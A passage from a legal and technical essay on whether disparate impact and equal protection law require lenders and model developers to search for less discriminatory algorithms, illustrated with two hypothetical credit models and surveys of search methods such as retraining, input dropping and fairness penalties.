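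The causality requirement could also protect the owner of Model A. The owner would argue that the 18-point selection-rate gap reflects differences in income and credit history that the owner did not create. The plaintiff would have to connect the gap to the model, perhaps by showing that one input widens it while adding almost nothing to the prediction of repayment.

### A rival to Model A

Suppose the plaintiff overcomes these obstacles and her expert builds an alternative, Model B. Both models approve 5,640 of the 10,000 applicants, but not the same 5,640.

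| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 4,800 (60%) | 4,680 (58.5%) |
| Black applicants approved | 840 (42%) | 960 (48%) |
| Selection-rate gap | 18 points | 10.5 points |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Defaults among approved borrowers | 282 (5.0%) | 293 (5.2%) |

If each default costs the lender $8,000, Model B would cost it $88,000 more than Model A. The lender has never seen Model B and never looked for anything like it. The law has not settled whether the lender should have looked before deploying Model A.

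### Whether the firm must have known of the alternative

On the narrowest reading of "refuses", an employer is liable only if it knew of the alternative and rejected it before the lawsuit, because in ordinary English nobody can refuse something they have never heard of. This reading fits the pretext theory in *Albemarle*, but it rewards employers for not looking for alternatives. A similar rule for lenders would protect the owner of Model A because it never searched. If it had found Model B and kept Model A, the record of its search would be evidence against it.

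In 2013, a commenter urged HUD to require proof that the defendant knew of the alternative and refused it before the lawsuit. HUD rejected this requirement for housing because it would discourage defendants from considering alternatives, and disagreed that *Wards Cove* compelled it. The *Wards Cove* majority described plaintiffs who propose alternatives and an employer that then refuses them, which could happen during the lawsuit. Counting a refusal during the lawsuit is also the more natural reading of Title VII, where "refuses" is in the present tense and Congress did not mention earlier knowledge. But that reading gives employers little reason to search early, since they could wait for a plaintiff to produce an alternative and then adopt it.

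HUD's approach gives the lender that owns Model A a stronger reason to search for a less discriminatory model, because the plaintiff can win by proving that a model like Model B could have met the lender's needs, whether or not the lender knew of it. But the lender has no duty to search, because if no such model exists, a lender that never searched is not liable under the alternatives step. Richmond, by contrast, was at fault partly because its council had not considered any race-neutral means.

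### How much accuracy or money the firm must give up

If "equally effective" allows no loss, the 11 extra defaults seem to rule out Model B. But test data rarely measure performance that precisely. With 5,640 loans, the standard error of either default rate (roughly how much it would vary by chance) is about 0.3 percentage points, while the difference between the models is only 0.2 points. A court would have to decide whether "equally effective" means identical results on the test data or results too close to tell apart.

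The standards could lead to different outcomes for Model B. The table applies the two employment cases to lending by analogy.

| Standard | How well the alternative must work | Extra cost | Would Model B qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Albemarle* (1975) | It must also serve the employer's interest | No stated limit | Probably |
| *Wards Cove* (1989) | Equally effective | Relevant to effectiveness | Only if the court treats the default rates and costs as equal |
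| HUD, 2013 and 2023 | It must serve the defendant's interest | No fixed limit | Probably, if it still controls credit risk |
| HUD, 2020 (never in effect) | Equally effective | No materially greater cost | Only if the rates count as equal and $88,000 is immaterial |
| Credit commentary | As well | What is reasonable | Unclear |

The Office of Legal Counsel favours the strict approach, which requires an alternative to be equally effective. When it quoted Title VII in June 2026, it inserted the words "an equally effective" in brackets. This reading would make the statutory test less demanding for employers than the constitutional one, because an employer could reject an alternative that works only "about as well".

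Searching for an alternative could be worthwhile even under a strict standard. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that when a model has a disparate impact, another model almost always exists that performs equally well with less of it. In *Watson* and *Wards Cove*, the justices discussed the burden of the proposed alternative, not the expense of finding it. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes the test more broadly, as whether the defendant could have found the alternative without undue hardship. On that account, a lender could defend itself by showing that Model B would have been too expensive to find.

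### Whether alternatives matter at the necessity step

The defendant bears the burden of proving business necessity, so the case for a duty to search would be much stronger if necessity depended on whether alternatives exist. A practice hardly seems necessary if a less harmful one would do the same job. On that reading, the owner of Model A would have to prove that no model like Model B would meet its needs, which it could hardly do without a search.

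Some authority supports this view. Burger wrote of "unnecessary" barriers in *Griggs*, and HUD said in 2013 that it used "necessary" in its ordinary sense. Even in *Wards Cove*, the majority treated alternatives as part of the justification phase, though it left the burden of proof with the plaintiff.

The structure of Title VII suggests that employers don't have to rule out alternatives to prove necessity. An employer is liable if it fails to prove necessity, or if the plaintiff proves an alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. If proving necessity already required ruling out alternatives, the separate alternatives step would have almost no purpose. HUD's 2013 rule likewise makes the plaintiff prove the alternative, although some commenters wanted defendants to prove that none existed. In *Inclusive Communities*, Justice Kennedy connected alternatives with the defendant's justification,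 but he still expected the plaintiff to produce an alternative.

On the better reading of existing law, the owner of Model A must therefore show with evidence that the model predicts repayment and serves the owner's need to control credit risk. The owner need not prove that every other model would be worse.

This allocation matters because plaintiffs are poorly placed to find alternative models. The *Wards Cove* majority expected them to rely on employers' files, including the impact records that federal hiring guidelines required. Those records can show how a current practice affects each group, but not how an untried model would perform. Cen and colleagues describe a plaintiff challenging an AI hiring tool who lacks the computing power and data to train a comparable model. When she asks for the defendant's data or access to its model, the company objects that these are trade secrets, and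 the judge agrees.

One proposed method would let a plaintiff prove that a better model exists without building it at full size. She would train as few as seven small models, measure how performance and disparity trade off, and extrapolate to a model as large as the defendant's. She would still need a sample of the defendant's training data and estimates of the size of the defendant's model and dataset. The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data.

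Writing in 2024, Black and colleagues instead proposed making defendants prove, as part of their justification, that they had made a reasonable search for a less discriminatory alternative before deployment. No court had addressed such a duty at the time.

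## Whether the constitutional test implies a duty for developers

The duty that Black and colleagues propose would require a change in disparate impact law. Nobody would need that change if the constitutional test already bound developers. The argument that it does would run as follows:

1. A government that uses race in a decision must show that it considered workable race-neutral alternatives.
2. The developer of a scoring model is in the same position as a government.
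3. A model uses race if its results differ by race.
4. A model with less disparate impact is a race-neutral alternative of the required kind.
5. The government must consider the alternatives before it acts.
6. Therefore, a developer must show, before deployment, that it considered a model with less disparate impact.

The premise about governments is sound, and it applies to federal agencies as well as cities and states. Congress's 1977 preference for minority contractors received lighter review than Richmond's quota did. In *Adarand Constructors v. Peña* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court ended that difference and called for a detailed examination of federal racial classifications, "as to both ends and means." The premise about timing is nearly as secure. Richmond's empty record counted against the city, but a late review does not always lose the case. Harvard won at trial although its committee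 reported years after the lawsuit began.

The other three premises fail. A company that writes a credit model and licenses it to a bank isn't part of the government, and neither is the bank. Delegated government power or federal funds could make the constitutional test apply, but it would still cover only the use of race.

It follows from *Washington v. Davis* that a model does not use race just because its results differ by race. A model might still use race indirectly, through inputs that stand in for it. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, accepts this for inputs that substitute almost perfectly for a protected trait, and would treat their knowing use as disparate treatment. He compares such inputs to a tax on wearing yarmulkes, which the Supreme Court has described as a tax on Jews. But few inputs are that closely tied to race. Income and credit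 history correlate with it much more loosely and also help predict repayment.

Even if a court overlooked both problems, the developer would be searching for a race-neutral alternative rather than a less discriminatory model. A race-neutral alternative to Model A would control credit risk without classifying applicants by race. Model A already does that, so the developer would have no reason to search further. Using a race-neutral alternative can even lead to a larger disparity. Suppose a county lends to small businesses and has two candidate models. One takes race as an input and approves 48 percent of Black applicants. The other ignores race, predicts repayment about as well and approves 42 percent. Narrow tailoring would require the county to use the second model, even though it approves fewer Black applicants.

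### How far the two tests overlap

Fagan sees a closer connection. He writes that disparate impact and narrow tailoring rules "accomplish the same thing", because both push a decision-maker towards a better means of reaching a legitimate goal. That is true in general terms, but the rules differ on almost every detail that would matter to a developer.

| | Narrow tailoring | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
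| Trigger | A government, or a body with federal funds, uses race | A neutral practice in employment, housing or credit causes a disparity |
| Object of the search | A policy that does not classify by race | A practice with less disparate impact |
| Burden | The government must prove that no workable alternative would do | The defendant must prove necessity; the plaintiff must then prove an alternative |
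| Required effectiveness | "About as well" | Disputed, from "serves the interest" to "equally effective" |
| Tolerated cost | "Tolerable administrative expense" | Unsettled; some authorities accept extra cost |
| Timing | Before adoption, and for as long as the policy lasts | Usually during a lawsuit |

The tests are most similar on effectiveness and cost. Black and colleagues collect Title VII decisions in which lower courts required only a "comparably effective" alternative, though other courts required an equally effective one. In a 2021 bulletin, the Federal Housing Finance Agency gave the example of an underwriting factor that greatly reduces acceptances of Black borrowers but only marginally improves the prediction of risk. In the agency's view, a lender that kept the factor would break the law because the model without it would be a less discriminatory alternative.

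Some agencies have also expected firms to give up money. The EEOC said in a 1971 decision that the expense an employer should reasonably bear rises with the size of the disparity. In 2015 and 2016, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took action against the lending arms of Honda and Toyota, which let car dealers add a markup to borrowers' interest rates. In each case it identified three alternative policies, all of which would have reduced markup revenue. These are settlements and guidance, not appellate rulings, but they are compatible with the "about as well" standard for governments.

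Fagan would go further and use one measure for both tests. Among models that reach a goal equally well, he would call narrowly tailored the one with the least "proxy power", meaning the least reliance on inputs that stand in for a protected trait. One way he suggests to measure this is to add race to each model and see how much that raises R-squared, the share of the variation in an outcome that the model explains. In his example, R-squared rises by 4 percent for a model with five proxies and by 6 percent for a model with ten, so the model with five counts as narrowly tailored. He suggests that lawmakers might eventually settle on a cap, such as 5 percent, below which nobody would have to keep searching.

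Another of Fagan's own examples shows a serious flaw in the measure. A bank predicts defaults perfectly from two inputs, a change of surname and the number of joint bank accounts, but these work only because they reveal who is divorced. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, that variable takes over all the explanatory power, but R-squared doesn't rise because it was already 100 percent. The measure would therefore give the lowest possible score for proxy power to a model made entirely of proxies. Comparing the groups' selection rates, as disparate impact law does, avoids this problem.

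### When a public agency puts race into a model

Strict scrutiny applies directly when a public agency builds race into its scores. Meyn (2021), in *Race-Based Remedies in Criminal Law*, proposes building race into the risk assessment tools that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again. His case study is Milwaukee County, Wisconsin, where judges use the Public Safety Assessment, a tool based on data from 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions. It considers nine factors, including age, prior convictions and missed court dates, but not race.

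Meyn argues that such tools reproduce discrimination by the police. A tool trained on arrest data may predict who will get caught rather than who will break the law. In Milwaukee County, Black residents were 3.2 times as likely as white residents to be arrested for marijuana possession. In Ozaukee County, immediately to the north, they were 34.9 times as likely.

His remedy, the "Racial Disparity Cap", would have each county calculate the average risk score of each racial group and subtract any excess over the white average from individual scores. In his example the averages are 5 for white defendants, 6 for Latino defendants and 7 for Black defendants. Three defendants with the same raw score of 7.3 would then receive different final scores:

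| Defendant | Raw score | Adjustment | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.3 | 0 | 7.3 |
| Latino | 7.3 | −1 | 6.3 |
| Black | 7.3 | −2 | 5.3 |

If a county treated every score of 7 or more as high risk, only the white defendant would be in that group. The county would have classified him by race, and Meyn accepts that this classification would have to survive strict scrutiny. The unadjusted tool would not have to, because, as he notes, *Washington v. Davis* probably protects race-neutral tools whatever their effects. The county therefore has a constitutional duty to look for alternatives when it uses race to reduce the disparity, but not when it leaves the disparity alone.

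Before adopting the adjustment, the county would have to consider race-neutral measures and show why they were not enough. Meyn's narrow-tailoring analysis begins with earlier attempts of this kind, and Milwaukee had made several. In 2015 the district attorney stopped prosecuting people for possessing drug paraphernalia and reduced prosecutions for low-level drug offences. In 2018 the city's police agreed to end a stop-and-frisk programme and to be overseen by an independent monitor, who later found progress slow and uneven. This record is much better than Richmond's and resembles the one that helped North Carolina defend its preference for minority subcontractors.

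It would probably still be incomplete, because a challenger could propose several other measures:

- The county could remove inputs that closely track race. Research from 1987 found that this made predictions of reoffending 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate, so the county would need to measure the loss on its own data.
- It could stop using predictions of arrests for minor offences, which depend heavily on where the police patrol.
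- It could compare how often the tool wrongly predicts rearrest for each group, and use the results to direct help to disadvantaged communities. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson has proposed this use of the error rates, which leaves individual scores alone.
- It could discount any conviction that began with an unlawful stop. This would help the people whom the police had wronged, whatever their race, as Justice Scalia suggested for contractors in *Croson*.
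- It could look for another race-neutral model that predicts about as well and produces a smaller difference in average scores.

The two searches overlap in the last of these. The county wants to reduce a racial disparity, so a neutral model that reduces it is both a race-neutral alternative and a less discriminatory one. For such an agency, the constitutional test implies a duty to consider models with less disparate impact. This duty is harder to meet if, as Black and colleagues argue, such models almost always exist. The county would have to show that it had looked for them and that none reduced the disparity about as well as the adjustment would.

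Other scholars have proposed different ways to use race in these tools. Aziz Huq would set the cutoffs for low, medium and high risk separately for each race, according to the costs and benefits of detention for that group, though he expects constitutional resistance. Deborah Hellman considers separate cutoffs unlawful but would allow separate tools for Black and white defendants, each built from race-neutral inputs. The difference seems small, since a clerk would still need to know a defendant's race to choose the tool.

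Meyn is more optimistic than either about strict scrutiny, because judges have often deferred to police departments and prisons that used race for reasons of safety. He wrote before the Harvard decision, and that decision makes his proposal much harder to defend. The adjustment gives every Black defendant the same two points, including those the police have never wrongly stopped, so it treats a group average as a fact about each member. A county might still argue that it was remedying specific, identified discrimination by its police, but it would have to explain why it didn't correct the affected records individually.

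### The argument from analogy

A developer might still owe a similar duty if the reasons for the constitutional requirement also apply to private models. Two reasons might apply, one about motive and one about information.

Courts can rarely observe why someone adopted a policy. An essay in The New York Review of Books explains that judges lack the time and means to study the politics behind every challenged law, so they have developed doctrines that "smoke out" improper motives indirectly. The search for alternatives can serve this purpose. If a city could have financed small firms of every kind but chose a racial quota, a judge may suspect that it wanted the quota for its own sake. Disparate impact law allows a similar inference. In *Albemarle*, the Supreme Court treated the availability of a less harmful test as evidence of pretext, and Black and colleagues suggest that refusing a workable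 alternative casts doubt on a defendant's motives.

The inference depends on whether the developer knew of the alternative. If the owner of Model A had found Model B and kept Model A, a court could fairly ask why, although the expected $88,000 in extra defaults might be an honest answer. But many developers measure only accuracy, and one who never compared results by race may simply not have thought to do so. Ignorance can be deliberate, but a court would need other evidence to find that it was. Courts also have less reason to suspect a neutral model than a racial classification, which they distrust from the start, because only the model's results could arouse suspicion.

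The point about information applies better to developers. A university knows how it chooses its students, and an outsider would struggle to prove that a different system would have worked, so courts make the university produce the evidence. A developer has a similar advantage over a rejected applicant, who may not even know that a model scored her, let alone which versions of it the developer discarded.

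This advantage is a reason to create a duty, but it doesn't show that one already exists. Many defendants know more than the people who sue them, and the law usually deals with this by letting plaintiffs demand documents. In *Washington v. Davis*, Justice White left any extension of the impact standard to legislatures. The analogy is best addressed to legislatures, or to courts interpreting an existing statute.

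### What Fisher presupposes

*Fisher* also supports the search by implying that it is lawful. *Teaching Materials for Fisher v* (2013) quotes the decision's rule that if a nonracial approach would promote the university's interest about as well, "the university may not consider race." That interest was the educational benefits of a diverse student body, including racial diversity. The constitutional scholar Reva Siegel argues that the Court therefore presupposed that a government may pursue a race-conscious aim by race-neutral means. Otherwise it would have been directing universities to unconstitutional alternatives.

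Choosing between neutral models by their racial results fits this description. Neither Model A nor Model B uses an applicant's race, and a public lender that preferred Model B for its smaller selection-rate gap would pursue a race-conscious aim by neutral means. Black and colleagues make a related argument, citing the legal scholar Sonja Starr, who reads the Harvard decision as restricting the means a government may use but still allowing it to notice a disparity and try to reduce it. They compare the search for a better model to choosing the site of a new school with racial integration in mind, which Justice Kennedy had approved.

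The argument has limits even as a defence of searching for a less discriminatory model. The Court's presupposition concerned an aim that it accepted as compelling at the time, and it may not accept every attempt to narrow a disparity. Model B would also approve 120 fewer white applicants than Model A. A white applicant who lost approval could argue that the lender chose Model B partly "because of" its racial effects, which is how *Feeney* defines discriminatory purpose. Siegel's reading answers that claim only if courts distinguish an aim of reducing a disparity from an aim of harming the group that loses approvals as a result. If Siegel is right, a legislature may require a search, but *Fisher* does not require one of a developer whose model is already neutral.

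### The statutory case for a duty to search

Black and colleagues derive their duty from the civil rights statutes and model multiplicity, not from the constitutional test. Model multiplicity means that many models can perform about equally well but treat people differently. Even if less discriminatory models are as common as Black and colleagues argue, developers will rarely find one by accident. Each choice of data, inputs or settings rules out other models, and a developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to revisit those choices.

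The legal step relies on the ordinary meaning of "necessity", under which a practice isn't necessary if a less harmful one would do. Black and colleagues limit this to alternatives that a reasonable search would have found, so at the necessity step the defendant would also have to prove that it searched.

A duty to search for alternatives has some support in older law. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, cite *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* (1971), where a federal appeals court required an employer to show that there were "no acceptable alternative policies or practices" with a smaller racial impact. Three other appeals courts adopted this approach by 1974. In 1975, the Supreme Court said in *Albemarle* that it was for the plaintiff to prove that an alternative existed. The federal hiring guidelines nevertheless told employers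 to investigate suitable alternatives when they validated a test.

Agencies later tried to put the burden on lenders and then gave up. In December 1994 the Federal Reserve Board proposed stating that a credit scoring system with a disparate impact could be unlawful unless it was justified by business necessity "with no less discriminatory alternative available". Commenters objected to how the Board had described the burdens of proof, and it deleted the passage six months later. HUD proposed similar wording for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in February 1995 and withdrew it that December, after Freddie Mac and the mortgage bankers' association objected. Black and colleagues use this history to show that their reading is not new, but it also shows that regulators considered the reading and backed away from it.

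One traditional objection to a duty to search for alternatives is that a defendant cannot prove a negative. HUD gave this reason in 2013 for leaving the alternatives step to plaintiffs. Black and colleagues answer that the duty they propose would require a defendant to prove only that it took reasonable steps, such as comparing the disparate impact of the versions it was already testing for accuracy. The defendant would not have to prove that no better model exists, or find the least discriminatory one. They also argue that multiplicity changes the question from whether an alternative exists to how much a firm should spend on finding it.

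This limit to reasonable steps is essential. If a better model almost always exists, and the law treated a model as unnecessary whenever a better one existed, almost every model with a disparate impact would be unlawful. A duty to search avoids that result because compliance depends on the developer's effort rather than on how its model compares with an ideal one.

In a case against the owner of Model A, the plaintiff would begin by proving the 18-point gap. The lender would have to prove that Model A predicts repayment and that it had searched. Three outcomes are possible:

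- If the lender never searched, it would lose at the necessity step, even if the plaintiff had never built Model B.
- If it made a reasonable search and missed Model B, it would pass that step. The plaintiff could still win by producing Model B at the alternatives step.
- If it found Model B and rejected it, it would have to show why business necessity required Model A.

The law is currently much more lenient toward a lender that never searched for a less discriminatory model than toward one that did. In 2019, Scherer and colleagues supported a rule that would preserve this difference. They thought it unfair to hold an employer liable for the past because a plaintiff later found a model the employer had not known about. Under their rule, a court could order changes for the future, but the employer would be liable for the past only if it had "actually considered and rejected" the better model.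 This protects an honest employer from being judged in hindsight, but it also makes every comparison a legal risk, whereas under Black and colleagues' rule the risk comes from failing to compare.

Their argument shows that a duty to search would serve the purposes of these statutes, and that a court could read one into the word "necessity" in employment law without new legislation. It doesn't show that the duty already exists, because Title VII's separate alternatives step still suggests that it doesn't. Black and colleagues acknowledge that HUD would probably have to amend its rule before housing defendants owed such a duty, and HUD has since proposed to remove that rule.

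The duty would also reach many developers only indirectly. The statutes apply mainly to employers, landlords and lenders, so a software company that sells them a model may have no legal duty to the applicants it scores. A bank that needed to prove it had searched for a less discriminatory model could require its supplier to provide the evidence as a condition of buying the model. Because civil rights laws do not cover everyone involved and lawsuits come only after the harm, Black and colleagues also propose regulation that would require a search during development. Regulation is the more dependable way to reach a software company that makes no decisions of its own.

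### Fagan's case for leaving the burden with plaintiffs

Fagan agrees that developers can often search more cheaply than the people they reject, but he doesn't trust them to do it. A defendant with a duty to search also decides when to stop. Searching costs money, and a company that profits from a discriminatory model has a reason to stop early or to be dishonest about what it found. A judge would have to review a complicated record to decide whether the search was reasonable, which Fagan expects to be expensive. Where a model is simple and the data are available, plaintiffs can search cheaply themselves.

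He would keep the burden on plaintiffs and have the court hold a competition between models. The court would reserve test data that resemble the defendant's real applicants, using synthetic records if necessary. Each side would build a model, ideally without seeing the test data, so that neither could tailor its model to them. The winner would be the model that achieved the defendant's legitimate goal with the least proxy power. Class actions and contingency fees could pay for the plaintiffs' work, or a philanthropist could fund a model that many plaintiffs could adapt.

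A competition between Model A and a model offered by the plaintiff would be a better test than any account the owner gave of its own efforts. If the plaintiff's model controlled defaults equally well on unseen data and approved more Black applicants, the court would have direct evidence that the disparity was avoidable. The court could also compare a transparent model with a secret one, or even with a committee, because it would judge only their results.

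Fagan's conclusion depends on his condition that plaintiffs get adequate testing data. Cen and colleagues show what can happen without it in their account of a plaintiff who faces a trade-secrets objection. Test data alone would not be enough, because each side would also need data to train its model. Fagan admits that the defendant may have an advantage because it has already collected training data. He expects public datasets to make up for this, but public loan data may not resemble one lender's customers closely enough to produce a model that works for them.

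Fagan also recognises that a defendant university could cheat by choosing its students by a secret method and then constructing an innocent-looking model that reproduces those choices. He suggests limiting the number of inputs, or making the university announce its model in advance and keep to it. An advance announcement would give the plaintiff a fixed model to challenge, but it would not show what else the university had tried.

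These objections are good reasons not to rely on a defendant's search alone. Black and colleagues' proposal does not do so, because it keeps the alternatives step, and a plaintiff could still answer a feeble search with a better model. A court could require the owner of Model A to explain what it tried before deployment and to hand over test data afterwards, which would help the plaintiff expose a dishonest search. Searching before deployment could also help people whom a later contest between models would not, because the lender might have been turning applicants away for years by the time the two sides had built their models.

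## Why less discriminatory models exist and how they are found

Black and colleagues base their proposed duty on the technical claim that a developer who looks for a less discriminatory model will usually find one. Published experiments mostly support this, although many of the reductions in discrimination are small and some disappear when researchers test the model on new people.

### How one dataset produces many models

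To train a scoring model, engineers start with records of past applicants and adjust the model until its predictions fit what those applicants did. Many of their choices have no single right answer. They choose the inputs, the type of model and the target (the outcome to predict), such as default within two years. They decide which records to train on and which to hold back for testing, and they fix settings such as how many levels a decision tree may have. The result can also depend on chance, because a random seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, can determine a model's starting values or the order in which it processes the records. Changing the seed or any of these choices usually produces a different model.

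The resulting models can be equally accurate because they differ mostly on borderline cases. Almost any competent credit model will approve someone with a high income and no missed payments. Near the cutoff, applicants carry similar risks, so approving one instead of another barely changes the expected number of defaults. But if one applicant is Black and the other is white, the choice changes each group's approval rate. Models A and B decide at least 240 of the 10,000 applications differently, but their default totals differ by only 11.

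In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) measured how much such models can differ. They used three public datasets, on incomes, employment and mortgage applications, and three common types of model. For each combination, they drew 3,000 records, trained 5,000 models on random portions of them, and tested every model on the full dataset. They repeated this with fresh draws, 45 times in all. The spread between the largest and smallest selection-rate gaps was often about 20 percent, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 percent. The computing cost an estimated $165 for all the models, or about $0.00004 each.

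A large lender should expect less variety among its models, because credit developers often train on hundreds of thousands or millions of records, and more data tends to make models more alike. Training each model also costs more. Hays and colleagues therefore present their figures as an illustration rather than a forecast for industry.

### A formal definition

A search needs an exact description of its object. Let h₀ be the existing model and h a candidate to replace it. Let P stand for a model's performance and G for its selection-rate gap. The candidate is a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) if it meets two conditions:

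- P(h) ≥ P(h₀) − ε
- G(h) ≤ G(h₀) − δ

Here ε is the largest acceptable loss of performance, and δ is the smallest reduction in the gap that counts.

Many lenders measure performance by the AUC, or area under the curve. The curve shows, for every cutoff, what share of repayers and what share of defaulters the model would approve. The area under it equals the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen repayer above a randomly chosen defaulter. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Model A has an AUC of 0.780 and Model B has 0.779, so Model B ranks one fewer pair correctly out of every thousand. But it cuts the gap from 18 points to 10.5. Model B is therefore an LDA if ε is at least 0.001 and δ is no more than 7.5 points.

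The legal dispute over "equally effective" alternatives is largely about ε. Black and colleagues found that several credit agencies, in procedures they issued jointly, have asked for an "equally effective" alternative at some times and an "approximately equally effective" one at others.

Lenders have filled the gap with their own rules. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how US lenders test for discrimination. A few described choosing the fairest model within 1 or 2 percent of the best performance. With a 1 percent tolerance, any model with an AUC of at least 0.772 could replace Model A, and Model B would pass easily. Others worked with modelling teams that accepted no loss. One interviewee had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in the AUC was meaningful.

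Two interviewees pointed out that this strictness is inconsistent. A model's performance declines as the applicant pool changes, and some lenders let it fall by 2.5 or even 5 percent before they retrain. A lender that tolerates such a decline for its own convenience will struggle to explain why it rejects a less discriminatory model over a much smaller loss in performance.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a stricter definition. An LDA must be at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair as the existing model, and strictly better on at least one of these measures. A model that narrowed the gap but became slightly less accurate for white applicants would not qualify. The paper also develops a statistical test that assumes no LDA exists and rejects that assumption only if the data provide enough evidence. This protects a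 lender from losing a case over a chance difference.

### What "equal performance" hides

A lender uses one cutoff, but the AUC averages over all of them. Two models with the same AUC can perform differently at the lender's cutoff, perhaps because one is better at ranking very safe applicants and the other at ranking borderline ones.

Plain accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is also flawed because it counts every mistake equally. Suppose a lender earns one unit on a repaid loan and loses three on a default. A model that wrongly rejects 90 repayers and wrongly approves 10 defaulters costs the lender 90 + 30 = 120 units. A model that wrongly rejects 10 repayers and wrongly approves 90 defaulters also makes 100 mistakes, but it costs 10 + 270 = 280 units. Some of the interviewed lenders avoided this problem by forecasting dollars lost.

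An overall figure can also hide worse predictions for one group. Suppose Model A approves 840 Black applicants and 52 of them, or 6.2 percent, default. Model B approves 960 Black applicants and has 293 defaults across all groups, but that total doesn't show how many of the defaulters are Black. If 60 are Black, the Black default rate is 6.3 percent, and Model B has identified more creditworthy Black applicants. If 80 are Black, the rate is 8.3 percent, and Model B has done so less accurately. Approval rates and total losses are the same in both cases. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024), in *Modernizing Fair Lending*, warn that narrowing a gap in outcomes can make predictions less reliable for the most vulnerable borrowers. They propose that lenders and regulators weigh both problems together.

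Lending data have a further limitation, which statisticians call selective labels: a lender learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. Model B approves at least 120 people whom Model A rejects. If the lender's records come from Model A's decisions, they cannot show how many of those people would have defaulted. The plaintiff's expert must estimate that number, so the figure of 11 extra defaults is only as reliable as the estimate.

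### Repeated retraining

The simplest way to search is to repeat the training with different random seeds or different random samples of the records. The developer trains perhaps 100 models, discards any that perform too poorly, and compares the rest on records not used for training. It keeps the model with the smallest gap between groups and checks the result on records not used in either step. The developer needs data on race or sex to compare the finished models, but not to train them.

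*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) tested this method on two public datasets. One, Adult, comes from the 1994 US census and is used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The researchers trained 10,000 models of each kind, drew up to 100 at random, and picked the one with the smallest gap between men and women. They then compared it with the average of the drawn models on new records, and repeated the draw 2,000 times.

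They measured performance by utility, which is the share of qualified people the model selects minus a weighted share of unqualified people it selects. The table shows the results for Adult.

| Type of model | What varied | Change in selection-rate gap | Change in utility | How often the chosen model truly had the smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 points | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% |
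| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 point | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest | Seed | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |

The random forests, which combine many decision trees, became both slightly fairer and slightly more useful. The logistic regressions became less useful, partly because the researchers chose models only by their gaps and did not set a minimum utility. These reductions are much smaller than the spread that Hays and colleagues found. Hays and colleagues measured the distance between the extremes of thousands of models, whereas Laufer and colleagues measured the improvement over an average model that a developer could expect from a modest search.

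The second dataset, German Credit, has only 1,000 records, and its starting models had very small gaps. The search did not significantly reduce them. It identified the model with the smallest gap 0.4 to 1.8 percent of the time, about as often as picking one of 100 models at random would.

Even on Adult, the search for a fairer random forest usually passed over the model that turned out best on new people. This is normal in an honest search, because the model with the smallest gap on one set of records may have it partly by luck. It also weakens the case for Scherer and colleagues' rule, which makes liability for the past depend on having rejected a better model. A careful developer who compares 100 models rejects 99, and later data will often show that one of them was less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues therefore advise against punishing firms for having rejected such a model.

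A developer can widen the search by varying more than the seed. Some of the lenders that Black, Bogen and colleagues studied built thousands of candidates with different design choices. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, recommend a "horizontal search", which compares different types of model before fine-tuning any one of them, and demonstrate it on 2021 mortgage data. This approach suits a small organisation that lacks the resources for thousands of training runs, but the developer may miss a better version of a model type they have already ruled out.

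### Dropping or replacing inputs

Most of the lenders interviewed relied mainly on a method called drop-one. Engineers remove one input, retrain the model, record its performance and disparity, then put the input back and repeat with the next. The results show how much each input adds to the model's accuracy and to the disparity. The best candidate for removal adds a lot to the disparity but little to accuracy.

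Drop-one is easy to explain to a regulator, but it tests few of the possible alternatives. For a model with 40 inputs, it produces 40 alternatives, while there are 780 ways to remove two inputs and about a trillion possible sets of inputs. Removing one input may also have no effect if others carry the same information. If a model uses both income and rent, for example, it may rely more on rent once income is removed. Zest AI's *Automating the Search for the Fairest Model* describes drop-one models as losing much accuracy for little gain in fairness, though the company sells a competing search tool.

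Replacing an input can work better than dropping it. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) gives the example of gross income, which can understate what older applicants can afford because more of their income may be free of tax. A lender that adjusts for tax keeps a useful predictor and removes a source of bias against older applicants. Doing this requires understanding what the input measures, which is harder when a model has hundreds of inputs. Some lenders sort their inputs into a green list for those with a clear connection to credit, a yellow list for those that need more analysis, and a red list for those that are forbidden.

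### Changing the target

A developer can also change what the model predicts. Suppose a lender's model predicts whether a borrower will ever pay late, and Black borrowers in the lender's records more often paid a few days late but repaid in full. A model that predicted the lender's losses instead might approve more Black applicants and serve the lender better.

The engineers define the new target, relabel the past records, retrain, and compare the models' gaps. They cannot just compare the two AUCs, because each measures success at a different task. They have to judge both models by the same business measure, such as losses on a set of past loans. The new target may also introduce its own bias or take years to observe.

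Most published search experiments keep the target fixed, so they provide little evidence of how much changing it can achieve. Laufer and colleagues fix the target deliberately, but note that a plaintiff could challenge the target itself. Gillis and colleagues warn that finding no less discriminatory alternative for one target does not mean that none exists for another.

### Adding a fairness penalty

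The methods above generate models and then compare their gaps. A developer can instead make the gap part of what training tries to reduce. Ordinary training minimises the model's prediction error. Penalised training minimises this sum:

prediction error + w × disparity

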